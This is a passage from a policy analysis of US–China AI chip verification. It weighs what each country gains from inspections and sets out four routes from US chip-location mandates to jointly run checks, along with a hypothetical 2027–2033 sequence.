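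How much Washington would give up depends on whether its lead lasts. Chatham House argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. If so, Washington could get more for its advantage now than later. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the hardware lead is growing, with the American share of computing power rising and Huawei falling behind Nvidia. Both can be right, because a country with a shrinking share of computing power may still have enough to train dangerous models.

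### What Beijing would gain and lose

China would gain its first right to inspect American data centres, where most of the world's frontier computing happens. It might also get looser export controls in return, although equal inspection would not by itself oblige the United States to sell it anything. Supply matters to China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the semiconductor supply chain.

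The terms of the treaty would matter more to China than the number of inspections. A freeze on each country's computing power would preserve the American lead of about seven to one. A limit on the size of a single training run would be the same for both countries, and China could already reach most plausible limits. Washington would therefore have reason to prefer the freeze, and Beijing the training limit, even if both accepted the same inspections.

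A full register of chips in China's first declaration would reveal where they were, how many worked and how heavily the country relied on foreign hardware. China would then lose whatever advantage it gets from American uncertainty, and that advantage may be considerable for the weaker side. Huawei would also have to show its designs to foreign experts, who might pass on what they learned.

Smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's computing power, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Declaring them under a treaty would expose Chinese buyers and their suppliers to American prosecution, but hiding them would violate the treaty from the first day. A workable agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips smuggled in before it took effect. The United States would then have to accept the results of smuggling it had spent years trying to stop, though better export enforcement before the treaty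 would make that concession smaller.

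## How national chip rules could become jointly run verification

The United States runs its chip rules alone, but a treaty with China would need checks that both countries run. There are at least four ways to move to joint checks. American officials and companies could publish how the checks work, hand the servers and records to an outside body, open some American data centres in exchange for access to Chinese ones, or let each country run its own system and audit the other's. Some of these routes could begin without China's consent, which is useful because official talks have not yet covered chips.

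### US–Chinese talks in December 2026

When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

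US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description of the agenda on 10 November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

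Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). According to the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination on AI security risks (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither that account nor AsiaOne's mentions a separate November session of the dialogue. The leaders are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

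None of these agreements lets either country inspect or count the other's chips. The incident channel comes closest, because it would give each government someone to ask when something looks wrong. The dialogue also began inside trade talks, which may be an awkward setting for chip verification because either government could use an offer to share chip data as leverage in tariff negotiations.

### Four routes

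| Route | First step | Who must consent | What existing mandates contribute | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the specification and code | Nvidia publishes its server code and message format | Nvidia and other chip designers | Nvidia's open agent code, and results from any testing period | Trade secrets, or suspicion of hidden flaws |
| Move the servers and registry to an outside body | BIS certifies an independent operator | BIS and chip designers at first, then both governments and the countries that host servers | Servers, records and trained staff | Confidentiality rules, or disagreement over which body |
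| Open some domestic data centres | Each government names a few sites | Both governments, the owners and probably their customers | Inspection routines and attestation | Fear of spying, or an exchange that one side finds unequal |
| Run parallel national systems with mutual audits | Each government makes its own large chip owners report | Both governments | Methods for registers and audits of exported chips | No American duty on domestic chips, or false national records |

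### Publishing the specification and code

Nvidia has published the code of the Fleet Intelligence agent but not the code that evaluates the agent's readings. Publishing that code, the message format and the method for converting delays into distances would let Chinese engineers look for faults without negotiations with Beijing. Publication would do little to weaken a delay-based check, because the check relies on the speed of light and a key that would stay secret.

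Engineers would also need to know that the published code is the code in use. For firmware, they could build it from the published source, calculate the value a genuine chip should report and compare this with the value the chip signs, so they would no longer depend on Nvidia's reference values. Checking a server is harder, because its operator could show auditors one program and run another.

A public design can still contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency secretly weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, even though both specifications were public. They propose an international review in which designers justify every choice. If nobody can explain why a design uses a particular number, the reviewers should treat that number as a possible backdoor.

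Starting from an open-source project would arouse less suspicion than starting from a company's own design. Aarne and Petrie mention OpenTitan and Caliptra, which develop security modules for chips, and seL4, a small operating-system core. These projects have limited resources, but governments or philanthropists could easily give them more.

Nvidia is the most likely to object. A chipmaker's security features can be so closely tied to the rest of its chip that explaining them would expose other trade secrets, and rivals would struggle to copy the features alone. The Commerce Department could overcome some of this reluctance by approving only mechanisms with a public specification. But publication alone would let Chinese engineers study an American system without giving them any role in running it.

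### Moving the servers and registry to an outside body

Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chip makers would supply the keys and set up the landmark servers, and BIS would keep the registry. CSET instead recommends that a "BIS-certified trusted third party" run the landmark servers and the servers that collect reports, to avoid conflicts of interest. Changing who runs the servers should be technically easy, because an operator can check a chip's signature using Nvidia's public certificates, without the chip's secret key.

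Outsiders could also carry out inspections. Onni Aarne and Erich Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, propose that importers of certain goods hire a private auditor to look for diversion. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their inspection plans and penalise any that failed to carry them out. Candidates include the big accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV. BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of the licence, or waive the licence requirement for importers that hire one.

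The case for this rests mostly on BIS's limited capacity. According to Aarne and Grunewald, BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia and makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products. They estimate, with high uncertainty, that three BIS employees could set up the auditor programme in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it.

They also estimate that 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. A simple case gives the same answer. Suppose the million chips sit in 140 equal data centres and auditors make 420 random visits in six months. The chance that they never visit a particular site is

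(1 − 1/140)^420 ≈ 0.05.

This assumes that one visit is enough to expose a diversion, but the Super Micro defendants' replicas were allegedly meant to keep visits from doing so. Inspections cost little enough that they could be made more careful. Aarne and Grunewald put the cost at $2.5 million a year per million chips, or about $3,000 a visit and 0.005 percent of the price of the chips.

The weak point is that the importer chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor may lose clients to a lenient one. BIS can easily punish an auditor for skipping planned inspections, but it would find it much harder to punish one for careless inspections.

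Neither CSET's operator nor these auditors would satisfy a state that distrusts Washington. Both arrangements address the suspicion that Nvidia will go easy on its customers, whereas China suspects the American government. BIS would decide who was qualified, could withdraw that approval, and would receive the reports.

Independent inspection firms would be easier to convert to joint verification than a service inside Nvidia. SGS is Swiss and Bureau Veritas is French, and Beijing could accredit the same firm as the US Bureau of Industry and Security. If both governments received each report at the same moment, and neither could dismiss the firm alone, the firm would have much less reason to favour either. Each government would still worry that the other had recruited some of the firm's staff.

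An international body would be a further step. Aarne and Petrie expect it to start with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology while it works on a permanent one. It would also oversee production, keep the registry and decide which chips are powerful enough to be covered.

Congress could easily add a clause to the Chip Security Act that anticipates such a transfer, as the American nuclear agreement with Japan did. Congress would probably also have to loosen the confidentiality rules for company information in the Act's June text.

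Choosing a body to run the verification could be harder than drafting the law. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, Xinhua's Japanese service reported in September. Trump might accept a small technical body with two members more readily than a UN agency, but it would not be what China has been asking for.

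### Opening some data centres on each side

Each government could instead invite the other to apply the same location and identity checks at a few data centres. The United States did something similar when it let nuclear inspectors practise at civilian reactors. The first sites could be commercial ones that do no military work and whose customers agree to the checks in advance.

Visits could follow the same routine as export inspections, with cameras monitoring the equipment between visits. Avellar and Grunewald note that nuclear inspectors can combine cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around guarded items, so a cheater would have to fool several devices at once. The nuclear agency's own tamper-resistant cameras are not for sale, so somebody would have to adapt commercial ones or make more.

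Both countries have Nvidia chips, so a trial could test comparable hardware by starting with H20s or H200s that Chinese companies bought legally and leaving Huawei's chips until later. China would have to rely on American keys during the trial, but the risk would be limited to a few buildings. Chinese landmark servers could in turn time the replies from chips in Virginia. Each side would need landmarks near the other's sites, because timing replies across the Pacific would give a distance bound far too loose to be useful.

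Neither government would offer a site where it was breaking the rules, so finding no violations at the sites visited would reveal almost nothing about the rest of the country. The visits would still be useful as practice. American officials would learn how long it takes to clear a visitor, which rooms the owner wants to keep closed, and who pays when a test interrupts a customer's work.

The exchange could fail if the two sides can't agree on equal terms, because the United States has much more computing power to inspect. The simplest rule for a trial would be for each side to open the same number of similar sites. Security agencies on both sides might still object to letting in any inspectors.

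### Parallel national systems with mutual audits

China and the United States could also keep their own keys, servers and inspectors, and let each other audit the results. Neither would have to use the other's equipment every day or agree on an international operator. This route probably requires the least trust at the start, but it needs the most new domestic law, because each government would have to impose duties on its own chip owners.

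The two systems would have to measure the same things. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies report each customer's total computing, calculated as

peak operations per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips.

A customer who runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, each at 40 percent of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, does about 10^24 operations, enough to reach the strictest limit in the treaty proposals. If the American system were set to assume 20 percent utilization for the same job, it would record half as much. The governments would therefore have to agree on the assumptions as well as the formula.

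A customer could also split its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share information to catch this, as banks do to detect fraud. With two national systems, a company could rent half its capacity in each country and stay under both limits unless the governments exchanged customer records. Governments are unlikely to want to do that, but they could start with customers above a high threshold.

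Auditors would have to repeat some of the national inspectors' work. If one in twenty inspection reports were false, repeating 60 inspections chosen at random would probably include one with a falsified report, by the same arithmetic as for missing chips. But a government that controls the site, the records and the national inspectors can prepare all three for an audit, so the auditors have to choose the sites and arrive before the government can do that. Mutual audits then start to resemble the foreign inspections that this route was supposed to reduce.

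Each bloc could also build the tamper-proof enclosures for the other's chips, which is one option in Aarne and Petrie. Each would then have good reason to make an enclosure that the other could not open. The blocs would not build each other's rule-enforcing processors, because either could hide a flaw in the processor and use that flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

### A hypothetical sequence, 2027 to 2033

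The second route, which moves the servers to an outside body, would make the most use of an American mandate. The sequence below is hypothetical, with illustrative dates and numbers, and no government has announced such a plan.

- **December 2027.** Commerce issues its final rule under the Chip Security Act. The rule accepts delay-based checks if their operator publishes the method and the error rate.
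- **June 2028.** BIS certifies a non-profit operator. It takes over landmark servers from Nvidia and begins to check 200,000 chips in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand.
- **2029.** The operator reports that 3 percent of the chips at correct sites fail a typical monthly check, which gives its staff 6,000 chips a month to explain. Malaysia and Singapore join its board and receive the results for chips on their own territory.
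- **2030.** Congress allows BIS to suspend its own checks wherever an international body takes over. Two American cloud companies volunteer one domestic data centre each.
- **2031.** After a serious AI incident, Washington and Beijing agree to a two-year trial with 20,000 Nvidia chips in each country. A new joint body hires the operator's staff and takes over its servers. Both governments guard the landmarks and receive every result at the same time.
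- **2033.** The governments either extend the trial to Huawei's chips or let it lapse. If it lapses, BIS resumes its own checks.

China's consent first becomes necessary in 2031, so if China refused, the United States would still have a better enforcement system than it has today. The sequence could easily stop before then, because in 2030 Congress would have to give up some control for a treaty that did not yet exist, and cloud companies would have little to gain from volunteering. The sequence also depends on an incident frightening both governments at the same time, which nobody can plan. Even if every step succeeded, the trial would cover 40,000 chips, enough to test the procedures but far too few to show that either country was obeying a limit on training.

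### Choices that keep joint use possible

In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, chip makers provide each chip's secret key. A maker that creates the key outside the chip could keep a copy, and a rival country could never be sure that it hadn't. A chip that generates its own key and never releases it avoids this problem. Inspectors from both sides could then visit the chip, watch it sign a challenge and enter its public key in a joint register. They would no longer have to trust Nvidia's list of existing chips, but they would still have to check that the chip's design did not leak the key.

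**Whether data reach intelligence agencies.** Export inspections can collect sensitive material. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, companies upload rack maps and facility layouts to an auditor or a BIS-run platform before a visit. Rules that protect these files from competitors may still let the CIA see them. A foreign government would want a legal ban on sharing them with intelligence agencies, preferably enforced by outside auditors. The agencies can safely share information with inspectors, though. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and report them to the international body, as they do with nuclear weapons.

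The Chip Security Act would neither require nor forbid a remote shutdown function. Firmware updates could add one later, so a promise about today's chips provides little assurance without some control over updates. Congress could ban the use of location software to disable chips. This would do little to weaken export enforcement, because BIS can refuse further sales, and it would address the part of China's 2025 complaint that seems easiest to resolve. Treaty partners could still add a shutdown function later if they all agreed on who controlled it.

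A public standard would let Google, Huawei and others build the same check into their own chips. If the standard named China as the forbidden place, however, it would need rewriting before China could use it, and Chinese officials would remember the original wording. CNAS (2025) recommends software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. It would be just as easy to let the checker name any permitted area, such as a particular part of Virginia or Guizhou, and have the owner prove that the chip is there.

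Rules about keys should come first, because a flaw in how a chip stores its key may last as long as the chip. Rules about intelligence are nearly as urgent, because a government cannot take back what its agencies have learned. The US government could publish the standards or ban remote shutdown later, but other countries might have settled on their own designs by then.

### Mandates first or joint design first

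One reason to start with national mandates is that official talks have not reached chip verification, while smuggled chips are already spreading. A mandate would also give an international body existing technology to build on, without which it could not quickly adopt a "better-than-nothing" standard.

Designing with treaty partners from the start would probably produce better hardware. Aarne and Petrie note that commercial chip designers cut corners on security testing as they race to release new products, and that buyers are poorly equipped to notice. They expect a patient, open process with expert review to do significantly better. Engineers from rival states would also see each other make every design choice, which is much more reassuring than inspecting a finished design for problems. And the partners would not have to replace millions of chips whose security one of them refused to accept.

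But joint design needs both governments to take part, and so far neither has offered to. Sharing unpublished chip designs with Chinese engineers could also require an American export licence. If BIS waited for a joint design, smugglers would benefit from the delay and China would have no more reason to negotiate than before.

The conflict is smaller for some parts of the system than for others. Aarne and Petrie think experts can check software, firmware and a processor's logical design after someone else has made them. Washington can therefore begin with these, if it publishes enough for others to check. Physical defences most need joint design because they are harder to check afterwards. The Chip Security Act does not require such defences, so the United States could enforce a location mandate while its engineers worked on enclosures with Chinese colleagues, perhaps starting with an open-source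 project in a third country.
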